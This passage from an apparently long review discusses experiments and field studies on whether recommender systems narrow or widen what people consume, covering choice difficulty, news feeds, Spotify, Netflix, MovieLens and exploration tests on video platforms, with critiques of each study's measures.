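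*Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg, 2016) reports a series of online experiments that tested the method with a film recommender. When overall quality was held constant, people noticed the diversity, found the diverse lists more attractive and had less difficulty choosing. Diversification could also make them more satisfied with the film they chose, especially when the list was short. In a later experiment, short diverse lists were as satisfying as ordinary lists sorted by predicted rating, and took less effort to choose from.

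The comparison with ordinary lists matters most to a designer, and in that comparison users found choosing easier but were no more satisfied. That still helps someone who wants to start watching, and users detected no drawback. A service could easily miss this benefit, or even count it as a loss, because scrolling through a difficult list adds to time in the app.

Purchase data, as well as questionnaires, give some support to the idea of choice overload. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment with 1.6 million consumers on a shopping site. It studied *retargeting*, in which a shop shows products to people who have visited before. As the number of recommended products increased, the chance that a person bought any of them first rose and then fell. The experiment tested the length of the list, so it doesn't show whether a more varied list of the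 same length would have sold more.

### News that resembles what people read before

News is a harder case than films because readers may want variety for reasons other than enjoyment and the catalogue changes every day. In a 2025 experiment, *More of the Same*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner compared feeds that were more or less similar to a reader's earlier choices. They recruited 200 people through a site for paid research participants, and 166 completed both sessions.

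In the first session, people browsed recent articles from 15 news outlets and saved at least five. The system built a profile of each person from the words in their saved articles. It then scored new articles, weighting similarity to the profile at 60% and freshness at 40%, and labelled them "familiar" or "novel" based on the score. Two days later, one group got a feed that was 70% familiar and 30% novel, and the other group got the reverse.

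| Second session | More similar feed | Less similar feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles that felt familiar | 71% | 36% |
| Perceived diversity (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| Satisfaction with chosen articles (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Articles clicked | 5.51 | 4.06 |
| Articles clicked in the first session | 5.85 | 5.75 |

Readers clearly noticed the difference in familiarity, but they found the two feeds equally diverse. These findings are compatible because the experiment changed how much the articles differed from a person's reading history, which is separate from how much they differed from one another.

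The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant. Kasangu and colleagues call the two feeds equivalent on this measure, which is too strong. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from their figures, runs from about 0.06 points in favour of the similar feed to 0.44 points in favour of the less similar one. Readers are therefore unlikely to have been much less satisfied with the less similar feed, and may have been more satisfied.

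Clicks, by contrast, fell by 1.7 articles per person with the less similar feed and by 0.3 with the similar one. The researchers describe this difference as not significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The click and satisfaction results can both be true because the satisfaction questions covered only the articles that people had chosen. A reader who finds three good articles instead of five may like those three just as much.

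The two feeds may have differed in how fresh their articles were as well as in how closely the articles matched the reader's interests, because the scoring formula counted both freshness and similarity. If the freshness bonus ran from 0 to 1, a brand-new article needed a similarity of only 0.17 to count as familiar, while an article with no bonus needed 0.83.

In a longer study, *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to read both domestic and world news while still matching their interests. They followed 120 US news readers for five weeks on POPROX, a platform for news recommendation experiments. Calibrating by topic alone can fail because a reader interested in business and health could get the right mix of topics entirely from domestic stories. One of their two methods calibrated the list by both topic and location. The other used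 a language model to tailor how stories were presented to each reader.

Sun and colleagues report success with the calibration method. Five weeks of ordinary news reading is a much better test than one session with an unfamiliar website, since people have time to ignore a change that doesn't interest them. But the researchers, not the readers, chose the goal of wider coverage, and a person can read more world news without enjoying it more or feeling better informed.

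### Liking a list and being better off

The people in these studies are rarely typical users. BookCrossing and MovieLens members care enough about books or films to rate them for free, and may already know the obvious choices. Paid participants, by contrast, may pick a film for a questionnaire with no intention of watching it, so a poor choice has no consequences for them.

A single answer is also a noisy measure of what a person thinks. In the experiment by Kasangu and colleagues, satisfaction scores from the two sessions had an agreement of only 0.43, where 1 means people answered consistently. The feed had changed in between, which explains some of the difference, but two days is short compared with the years people spend using a news service.

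Immediate judgements of a list could understate the value of variety, because boredom takes time to develop. They could also overstate it, because people may rate a list more highly for including a serious documentary that they like the idea of but will never watch. Researchers can't tell which error is larger if they only ask people to judge the list.

Questions about regret come closer to user welfare, because they ask people to look back on what they did. In a 2026 survey of 302 short-video users with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), both groups found the recommendations relevant, but they differed in how much they regretted their use. A question about relevance alone would not have revealed that difference. The survey can't show that the recommender caused the regret, since people who find it hard to stop may regret time spent on many things. It suggests that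 a service that trains its ranking on survey answers needs to choose its questions carefully, and that an average over all users can hide a group that is served badly.

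## Do live recommenders narrow what people consume?

Questionnaire studies seldom last more than a few weeks, but a streaming service can record everything its users play for years. Researchers can use these records to check whether people who rely on recommendations consume a narrower range of items, and whether people with a narrow range are more likely to leave the service. The records rarely reveal cause and effect, so researchers have also run experiments that vary how personalised the recommendations are.

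### Measuring the spread of a listener's taste

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied over 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. The researchers wanted a diversity measure that accounts for how similar songs are. Entropy calculated over individual songs gives the same score to someone who divides their time between two Beatles songs as to someone who divides it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

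They therefore used an *embedding*, which represents each song as an arrow in a space of 40 dimensions. Spotify's software learns the arrows from more than 850 million playlists by predicting each song from the songs around it, so songs that often share a playlist end up pointing in similar directions. If a user plays song $j$ a total of $w_j$ times, $\vec{s}_j$ is that song's arrow, and $\vec{\mu}$ is the average arrow over all the user's plays, then the user's *generalist-specialist score* is

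$$GS = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(\vec{s}_j, \vec{\mu})}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. A high score marks a specialist, whose songs are all alike, and a low score marks a generalist. Someone who plays only one song scores 1. Someone who plays two songs whose arrows are at right angles scores 0.71 if they play both equally often, and 0.79 if they play one three times as often as the other. The score had a correlation of −0.77 with ordinary entropy over genres, so the choice of measure mattered less than one might expect.

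### Generalists stay longer

Anderson and colleagues checked whether tens of millions of paying subscribers who were active in July 2018 were still active a year later. The table shows how many percentage points each group's rate of leaving was above or below the average.

| Activity in July 2018 | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | 30 above | 5 above |
| Highly active subscribers | 3 above | 7 below |

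The pattern was similar for people on the free version. Among the most active, extreme generalists subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for extreme specialists.

These differences are large, but they may not be caused by diversity. Anderson and colleagues point out that keen music lovers may both listen more widely and be more likely to stay with a music service. Suppose that 10% of keen listeners and 30% of casual ones leave each year, whatever they listen to, and that 80% of generalists but only 20% of specialists are keen. Then 14% of generalists and 26% of specialists will leave. That gap is slightly larger than the real one among highly active subscribers, yet in this example getting specialists to listen more widely would not reduce the number who leave.

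Diversity also seems to be partly a lasting trait. Users' diversity scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 with their scores a year later. Age is another possible explanation, because older users chose less varied music for themselves. None of this rules out a causal effect, but testing for one requires experiments that change how varied people's recommendations are.

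### Algorithmic listening

The researchers also calculated separate scores for music that users chose themselves, for instance by searching or playing their own collections, and for "programmed" listening, in which Spotify chose the songs. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied.

This could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, or that people turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. Programmed listening also includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors, so the comparison isn't purely between people and algorithms. The amount of listening may matter too. Someone who plays $n$ songs equally often, with song vectors all at right angles to one another, scores $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a person who hears only a handful of programmed songs will look like a specialist in their programmed listening.

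Anderson and colleagues report that users whose listening became more varied over the year did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. Their evidence is a comparison from July 2019, when these users played relatively more from their own playlists, and less from radio, charts and editors' playlists, than users whose listening had narrowed. It doesn't show how much either group's habits had changed since 2018.

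The study also included a week-long randomised test on 540,000 users of the free version. When a user opened one of seven playlists, each covering a decade of music, Spotify ranked the songs by popularity, by similarity to the user's past listening, or by a neural network's prediction. When Spotify ranked songs by similarity instead of popularity, specialists streamed 26% more songs and generalists 10% more, while skips rose by 2.9% among specialists and 4.7% among generalists. Generalists, the listeners most likely to subscribe, therefore benefited less from relevance ranking. The test did not measure whether anyone's listening narrowed.

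### Followers and ignorers on MovieLens

An earlier study of long-term records came to a more favourable conclusion about recommendations. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, followed users of the film site MovieLens and compared films by the descriptive tags that apply to them. The account by GroupLens (2014), the research group that runs the site, explains the method:

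1. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens had prompted, and the next three months of ratings, when people might be entering films they had seen before they joined.
2. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and measured how similar the films in each block were.
3. They compared a "following" group, who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with an "ignoring" group, who never took any.

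Both groups rated a narrower range of films over time, but the followers narrowed less and gave films higher ratings. The films that MovieLens recommended also became slightly more alike, so a researcher who looked only at the recommendations would have found narrowing and might have blamed the algorithm.

The users chose whether to follow recommendations, so the groups may have differed from the start. For example, people curious about unfamiliar films may be more willing to take suggestions. Ratings are also an imperfect record of viewing, since people watch the films elsewhere and don't have to rate them all.

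*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers a possible explanation for the finding that people narrow what they consume even without recommendations. In its model, users who try an item also learn about similar items. Suppose a viewer has enjoyed several war films and is sure that the next will be worth 6 out of 10, while a musical is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Both average 6, but a cautious viewer will choose the war film, learn more about war films, and choose another. If a recommender can show the viewer that the musical is worth 10, it removes the risk, and the viewer watches a wider range of films.

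In this model, a wider range isn't always better for the user. If every musical is worth a 2 to this viewer, watching only war films is best for them, even though it is the narrowest choice.

### Light and deep variety on Pinterest

Pinterest is a service for finding and saving images. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked at what these users did just before a lasting return, defined as at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% made such a return.

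People who see more images come into contact with more categories, so the researchers divided each activity by the number of images the user had seen that day, then compared the result with the user's own recent average. Before this correction, every kind of variety seemed to be associated with a higher chance of lasting return. Afterwards, light contact with many categories was associated with a lower chance, while deep engagement with several categories was still associated with a higher one. A diversity score that counts categories would treat the two behaviours alike.

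The negative result for light contact could come partly from dividing the number of categories by the number of images seen. Suppose someone touches 10 categories on a day when they see 100 images, and 16 on a day when they see 400. They explored more on the busier day, but their categories per image fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If busy days tend to come before a return, this measure will tend to be low then, even if light browsing does no harm. The result for deep engagement stayed positive despite the same division, so it is more solid. Both results are correlations among people who had almost stopped using the service, and may not apply to regular users.

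### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned personalised podcast recommendations to Spotify users. The 852,937 participants were paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, the row showed ten podcasts that a neural network chose based on each user's music listening and demographic details. For the control group, it showed the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

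The researchers measured individual diversity as the entropy of a person's streams across 13 podcast categories, and aggregate diversity as how far listeners' category mixes were from the average mix.

| Outcome | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Number of people who streamed any podcast | +36.33% |
| Individual diversity among people who streamed | −11.51% |
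| Individual diversity among all users | +21.16% |
| Aggregate diversity among people who streamed | +5.96% |

Holtz and colleagues conclude that there can be a trade-off between engagement and diversity. Personalisation changed who listened, so the experiment's best-known figure, the 11.51% fall in diversity, isn't a straightforward causal effect. Suppose that 10 people in a control group of 100 listen to podcasts, each with an entropy of 0.6. In a second group of 100, 10 similar people listen in the same way, and personalisation attracts four newcomers with an entropy of 0.2 each. Average diversity among listeners is 19% lower in the second group, at 0.49 instead of 0.60, although nobody's listening has narrowed. Across all 100 people, counting non-listeners as zero, it is 13% higher.

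To address this problem, the researchers estimate the effect separately for people who would have streamed a podcast in either group. Diversity fell for these people too, by 0.07 on the entropy scale. To make this estimate, the researchers assume that age, gender and length of membership account for the relevant differences between these people and the newcomers. These people also streamed slightly fewer podcasts when recommendations were personalised, which may have lowered their entropy a little.

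The category labels add more uncertainty. A podcast can have several labels, and the researchers divided each stream equally among them. A single stream therefore has an entropy of 0.69 if the podcast has two labels and 0 if it has one. The people who listened only because of personalisation averaged about 1.5 podcasts over the two weeks, so for many listeners the score may largely reflect how many labels a podcast's makers had given it. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall came from this. The experiment is good evidence that personalisation gets people to try podcasts, but weaker evidence that it narrows an established listener's habits.

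The effects were strongest on the home screen. Among people who streamed from it, the diversity of those streams was 17.70% lower with personalisation, compared with 3.31% lower for streams from other parts of the app. The differences between the groups shrank quickly when the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalised suggestions don't seem to have changed people's lasting tastes. However, the groups would probably have converged anyway, because Spotify first removed the row altogether and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May.

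### The reverse pattern in a shop

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomised experiment with about 1.1 million customers and 82,290 products at a large North American retailer. They compared standard collaborative filters ("customers who bought this also bought") with no recommendations. The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products, and filters that learned from purchases did so more than filters that learned from product views. Holtz and colleagues describe the retailer's recommendations as having a neutral to positive effect on individual diversity, so the results were nearly the opposite of Spotify's for both individual and overall diversity.

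Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed in theory that a recommender can make sales more concentrated even when customers truthfully report that it helps them discover things. It can introduce each shopper to products that are new to them, but these are often the same products for everyone.

Aggregate diversity can fall even when obscure products sell more copies. According to a Wharton summary of the retail research, niche items gained sales but lost market share. If a shop's bestsellers go from 80 sales to 120 and its niche products from 20 to 24, niche sales rise by a fifth, but their share falls from 20% to 17%. Customers who found those extra niche products may well be better off despite the fall in aggregate diversity.

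### Personalisation against a popularity ranking

More recent experiments have mostly found that personalisation spreads consumption more widely. Sohn, Kim and Lee (2026), in *When Personalization Expands Markets*, randomly assigned 400,000 users of a service for serialised digital content to popularity-based or personalised recommendations for 91 days. Personalisation raised total engagement, paid consumption and the number of new titles people took up, and made consumption less concentrated across the 714 titles. They argue that serials make this easier, because an episode takes little commitment and people can follow several serials at once while they wait for new instalments.

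The extra money may have come from other services, and the extra time from those services or from sleep, so people weren't necessarily better off. The fall in concentration is for the audience as a whole, so individual readers could have read more widely or more narrowly.

A small amount of personalisation made reading more diverse at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 34-day test on about 58,000 subscribers. Editors still placed the top stories by hand. For most of the other places on the page, the existing system ranked articles by popularity, recency and past click rate. In the test version, a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20% of the score. Coverage of the available articles also rose, and readers' clicks depended less on how popular an article was.

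Readers with personalised recommendations clicked on about 1% more articles in total, but articles appeared on their screens about 12% fewer times because they scrolled less. Their click rate therefore rose mainly because they found articles sooner. A newspaper that judged its system by how much people scrolled would have misjudged this change as a loss.

Personalised news can still narrow what an individual reads. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen in which personalisation on a news website made individuals' reading less diverse, even in parts of the site that were not personalised.

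### What Netflix viewers would watch otherwise

A company is unlikely to switch off its main recommender for long, so Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix used a simpler one. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to 35 days of data from about two million US users in early 2025. The model separates how much a user would want a title anyway from the added effect of seeing it recommended. Much of the evidence on that effect comes from the recommender's random exploration. To check the model, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they randomly promoted some kinds of title and demoted others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch.

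The table shows the estimated effect of replacing the current recommender. HHI and the Gini index measure how concentrated viewing is across titles, so lower values mean more aggregate diversity.

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

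In these estimates, the current system produces the most engagement and spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would. Moderately popular titles gain the most from being recommended to the right people, since big hits need recommendations less and very obscure titles may be too hard to match with an audience. In an interview with Kellogg Insight (2026), Aridor suggested that recommenders of ten years ago may have had a "clustering problem" that today's system has largely avoided.

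The two concentration measures give very different results because HHI squares each title's share, so it depends mostly on the biggest hits. A title that goes from 5% to 6% of all viewing adds 0.0011 to HHI, while a title with 0.01% contributes almost nothing. The Gini index measures inequality across the whole catalogue, which hardly changed. The simpler systems would make the hits bigger but barely change how the other titles compare with one another.

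The comparison with matrix factorisation probably overstates the current system's advantage, because the researchers used a basic version of matrix factorisation and didn't tune it. But they also assume that viewers would trust a worse recommender as much as the present one, so the estimated losses may be too small. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

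Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about user welfare, but they say that diversity matters for long-run satisfaction and cite the Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues as evidence. That study concerns how varied each person's listening is, while HHI measures how viewing is spread over the catalogue. The Netflix results are strong evidence that modern personalisation need not concentrate an audience on a few hits, but they don't show whether it narrows what each person watches.

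### An estimate of welfare in music

Schnidman (2025), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, goes further and estimates consumer welfare, using a model in which record labels respond to Spotify's recommender. The model uses data from 160 million listening sessions in 2018 and Spotify's daily charts. In the model, labels release a song if they expect it to earn more than it costs, and Schnidman estimates a fixed cost of $170,000 for a song that reaches the top 200.

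Schnidman concludes that recommenders have reduced the variety of music but left listeners better off overall. With random recommendations, songs would be 33 seconds longer on average and vary more in length, but labels would release fewer of them and consumer welfare would be 4% lower. With recommendations based only on popularity, welfare would be 13% lower.

Part of the lost variety comes from what labels choose to make. In Schnidman's estimates, listeners are more likely to play longer songs, but the recommender is more likely to suggest shorter ones, so labels release shorter songs. As in the clickbait model described earlier, creators adapt to what the platform rewards. Even so, Schnidman estimates that random recommendations would be worse for listeners, because they would remove much of the benefit of matching songs to people.

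Economists who use this kind of model infer welfare from choices, so they assume that the more often people play a song, the more they value it. They can therefore estimate the benefit of finding music that people will play, but they would also count a song played out of habit as a benefit.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares personalised recommendations with.

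| Evidence | Alternative to personalisation | Result with personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Podcasts popular with similar people | Individual diversity lower among listeners, aggregate diversity higher |
| Serialised content | Popularity-based recommendations | Aggregate diversity higher |
| Aftenposten | Mainly popularity and recency | Aggregate diversity higher |
| Netflix model | Most popular titles | Aggregate diversity higher |
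| Online retailer | No recommendations | Individual diversity the same or higher, aggregate diversity lower |
| MovieLens | Users who ignored recommendations | Individual range narrowed less |

A popularity list shows everyone much the same items, so almost any personalised system will spread an audience across a wider range of items. But a popularity list can still be quite varied for an individual, because hits come from many genres. Suppose a listener would play two genres without recommendations, four from a list of hits and three from a personalised list. The personalised list widens this person's range compared with no recommendations but narrows it compared with the hits. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, which found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, after they took up streaming services. So a service can broaden its users'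 tastes overall even if its recommender leads to less varied listening than the rest of the service.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the retailer's partly because they measured categories, while Lee and Hosanagar measured sales of individual products. This can't be the whole explanation, because aggregate diversity also rose across individual podcasts: personalisation lowered the Gini index of streams for the 1,000 most popular podcasts from 0.69 to 0.64. The comparison group and the algorithm are more likely reasons. A filter that learns from purchases has little information about products that few people have bought, whereas Spotify's network could use a person's taste in music to suggest a podcast with a small audience.

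The type of product probably matters too. A household that has just bought a kettle doesn't need another, so a shop has reason to suggest something different, whereas a podcast listener who enjoys one true crime series may want more like it. News changes daily, so no article can dominate for long, but a film service can recommend the same favourites for years.

The experiments are also short compared with how long people use a service. The podcast test lasted two weeks, and Spotify didn't update its suggestions during that time, so there was no feedback loop to observe. The serialised-content test lasted three months. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated prolonged use with MovieLens data and found that individual users' range narrowed substantially. In the real MovieLens records, which cover longer periods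 than the experiments, the range of people who followed recommendations also narrowed, but less than that of people who ignored them. Users weren't assigned to either group, so the recommendations may not explain the difference.

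## Experiments that add diversity or exploration

The experiments described so far mostly compared personalised recommendations with simpler ones. Other live tests add diversity or *exploration* (showing items the system is unsure about) to a recommender that already works well. If optimising for accuracy serves users badly, they should respond better after such a change.

### Same diversity, different results

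To re-rank its home page, YouTube adopted a determinantal point process, which scores a whole list for relevance and variety together. Wilhelm and colleagues at Google reported in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) that this made users more satisfied in live tests, in both the short and the long term. Of the two live tests of the method mentioned earlier, one raised viewing time and the other sharply cut the click rate. Testing one re-ranked list against one original can't show why the method helps in some cases and hurts in others.

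In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Google tested several ways of adding variety to the same recommender, on a commercial platform with billions of users. Comparing methods on one system gives a better idea of what users respond to. The recommender used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program receives a numerical reward for choices that turn out well. It picked a few hundred candidates from 10 million items, and a separate model ranked them together with candidates from other sources.

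The first change rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices over more items, whether or not users liked them. To encourage the discovery of new interests, the second quadrupled the reward when a user enjoyed an item from a topic they hadn't interacted with in the past week. Because this bonus multiplied the reward, a surprising item that the user ignored still earned nothing. A third kept the bonus and also marked each such discovery in the user's history so that the recommender could follow up on it.

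The researchers measured accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity offline for every version. They defined diversity as intra-list distance by topic and based novelty on popularity, with values closer to zero for more obscure items. Serendipity counts liked items from topics new to the user in the past year.

| Version | Accuracy | Diversity | Novelty | Serendipity | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
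| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 | |
| Weak spreading | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Strong spreading | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Bonus for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 | Better than the original |
| Bonus and marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 | Better than the bonus alone |

Strong spreading had the highest novelty and the same diversity as the bonus, but only the bonus increased users' enjoyment of the platform. Both successful versions were about 10% less accurate than the original, so a company that chose by offline accuracy would have rejected them. Serendipity was the only measure that was clearly higher in the successful versions but not in the failed ones.

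Differences in accuracy as well as diversity could explain part of this pattern, since strong spreading also lost the most accuracy. But weak spreading brought no significant gain, even though it was as accurate as the bonus version and more diverse than the original.

When the researchers gave the bonus for unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics, serendipity measured by creator rose from 0.078 to 0.087, but the live result was neutral. The evidence linking serendipity to enjoyment comes from a handful of versions of one system, and Chen and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis.

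The test of the bonus ran for six weeks. Users who got it engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened over time. The test of the marker ran for two weeks and compared it with the bonus alone. To judge long-term experience, the researchers counted how many *casual* users, active on one to four days in the past fortnight, became *core* users, who visit much more often. The marker significantly increased that number. Accuracy and diversity stayed about the same, novelty rose slightly, and serendipity rose only from 0.044 to 0.046. Two weeks is also a short time for judging long-term experience.

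### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the value of exploration

Exploration can help users find new interests and help new and obscure items reach an audience. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), also at Google, studied the second benefit in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a short-video platform with billions of users. They observe that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no gain in engagement, or even a loss, and argue that such tests can't detect much of the benefit.

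Exploration makes recommendations worse at first, because users see some videos that they don't like. The benefit comes later, once the system has found good videos that it would otherwise have overlooked. In an ordinary test, both groups share one catalogue, so the control group also benefits from these discoveries, without having been shown the exploratory videos. The test also involves only a small share of users, who can't discover much in a catalogue of billions.

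Suppose exploration reduces each participant's enjoyable viewing by one minute a week. Suppose also that its discoveries later increase every user's enjoyable viewing in proportion to the number of participants, by three minutes a week if everyone takes part. A company then tests exploration on 5% of its users.

| Minutes per user per week | Explorers | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
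| Ordinary A/B test | −1 + 0.15 = −0.85 | +0.15 | −1 |
| Test that also splits the catalogue | −1 + 3 = +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Launch for everyone | −1 + 3 = +2 | | |

In the ordinary test, a change that would give everyone two more minutes appears to lose one minute. Su and colleagues avoid this by dividing the videos as well as the users. They randomly assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to each group and recommend to each group only its own videos, so a video that the explorers discover can't reach the control group. Because 5% of users are exploring 5% of the videos, each video gets as much attention as it would if everyone explored the whole catalogue. They keep all of a creator's videos in the same group, since success with one video could help the others.

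With this design, people may not behave as they would on the full service. Both groups have only a twentieth of the normal catalogue, and many people will find their favourite creators missing.

### How many more videos found an audience

In the first such experiment, the explorers' feed reserved some places for videos that were new or had few positive reactions. The system filled these places with videos similar to what each user had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for a reserved place and had to compete normally. The researchers counted only reactions after that point, so a video couldn't score well just because the experiment had promoted it.

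| Positive reactions after promotion ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The number of successful videos grew by about half even at the highest level, so exploration found future hits as well as videos for small audiences. The gap between the groups also widened over time, and creators in the exploration group were making more videos that caught on. But viewers have limited time, so some of these gains probably took viewing time away from established videos.

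More successful videos are good for creators, but the experiment doesn't show that viewers benefited. To make that connection, Su and colleagues ran a four-week test in the opposite direction, making the catalogue smaller. They hid a fixed random share of videos from each user in the treatment group. The hidden videos differed from user to user, so no video disappeared from the whole service. The system retrieved extra candidates to replace the hidden ones, so the ranking model had as many videos to choose from as before.

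The researchers measured the number of *satisfied daily active users*, meaning people who used the app that day and had an interaction that a model trained on survey answers predicted they would find satisfying. The number fell significantly no matter how many videos the researchers hid, and it kept falling during the test. The drop was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues infer that more users would be satisfied if more videos found an audience.

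That inference is plausible but indirect. Suppose a viewer would love 10 videos out of 1,000. Hiding a random 100 removes one of the ten on average. Adding 100 videos gives the viewer another to love only if the new ones are as good for that viewer as the old ones. The researchers have some evidence for this, because the videos that succeeded in the exploration group had much the same spread of popularity as those in the control group. But they acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough, and none of their tests tracked the same users to see whether exploration enlarged the catalogue and the larger catalogue then made those users more satisfied.

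### Exploring where the system is unsure

Reserved places are a crude way to explore, because they go to new videos even when the system can already estimate their appeal well. Su and colleagues also tried *Thompson sampling*, which ranks each video by a score drawn at random from its range of plausible scores. Suppose the system estimates that a viewer has a 50% chance of finishing video A and a 45% chance of finishing video B. If both estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points, B will outrank A about 4% of the time, but this rises to about 31% if B is new and its standard error is 10 points. As people respond to B, its range narrows and the exploration stops by itself.

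The researchers tested this for six weeks with 0.3% of the platform's traffic in each group. Positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the definition of "new". Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. An ordinary A/B test like this one can therefore detect a benefit when exploration helps the users who do the exploring. In a separate test that split the catalogue, the number of videos with more than 100 positive reactions rose by 5.3%, compared with 119% from reserved places.

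Exploration also produces better training data. An ordinary test hides this benefit too, because both groups' models learn from the same data. Su and colleagues therefore kept the two groups' data separate for three months and trained one model on each. They then served both models without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration group's data, and the gap was still growing when the test ended. This result leaves out any drawbacks of collecting the data, so it estimates only the benefit.

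### Recent tests on four services

Several newer tests use exploration in more targeted ways. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the video app Kuaishou, where they worked. The app occasionally inserts a random video at a random place in the feed. Part of the new model learns from people's responses to these videos, which are free of the usual bias in the logs. That part's scores then determine the ranking of ordinary videos.

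*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a source of surprising candidates to the recommender system of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app where most of the team worked. A language model uses a person's searches from the past 30 days to infer the likely need behind them, then suggests other products that would meet it. Someone who searched for a tent, for example, might be planning a camping trip and want a stove.

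*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a test of GLIDE, which generates podcast suggestions directly, as OneRec does with videos. The test added GLIDE's suggestions to those from existing sources, and the usual ranking model chose among them.

*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* describes a test on a large Asian video service, in which two university researchers added a curiosity score to the service's relevance score. The curiosity score is highest for items at a distance of $\tau(1-f)$ from what the user knows. Here $\tau$ is the distance the user has become used to through recent choices, and $f$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much they have already watched that is similar to the item. For a viewer with a $\tau$ of 3, the score peaks at a distance of 2.4 when $f$ is 0.2 and 1.2 when $f$ is 0.6. When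 $f$ is 0, the item sparks no curiosity because the viewer doesn't know enough to wonder about it.

| Service | Sample | Length | Effect on variety | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | 10% of traffic | Not stated | Number of interests per user +0.097% | Daily active users +0.069%, retention +0.029% |
| Dewu | 10% of users | Not stated | Items shown from new categories +4.62%, clicks on them +4.85% | Viewing time +0.15% |
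| Spotify | About 20 million recommendations shown per group | 21 days | Podcast streams outside usual habits +5.4%, those of new shows +14.3% | No fall in engagement or satisfaction |
| Asian video service | 516,201 users | One month in 2021 | Not reported | Clicks +2.75 percentage points, completed views +1.97 points |

Kuaishou's gain is tiny for any one person. Someone who opens the app on 200 days a year would open it on one extra day about every seven years. But on a service with 400 million daily users, that is about 276,000 more people a day. The increase in watch time was too small to distinguish from zero. The random videos seem to be a permanent part of the service, so the control group probably saw them too. If so, the test measures how much the system benefits from learning from these videos, without counting any annoyance they cause viewers.

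At Dewu, a rise in novelty brought a small rise in viewing time, but it isn't clear how much novelty rose. In the control group, 14.24% of the items shown came from categories absent from the user's last 200 clicks. The reported increase of 4.62% would bring that to 14.9% if it is relative, or to 18.9% if it is in percentage points. The share of novel items from the app's other sources of candidates also rose, to 16.17%. Yong and colleagues suggest that clicks on surprising items helped the rest of the system learn about users' new interests, which would mean that a feedback loop can widen the range of items people see as well as narrow it.

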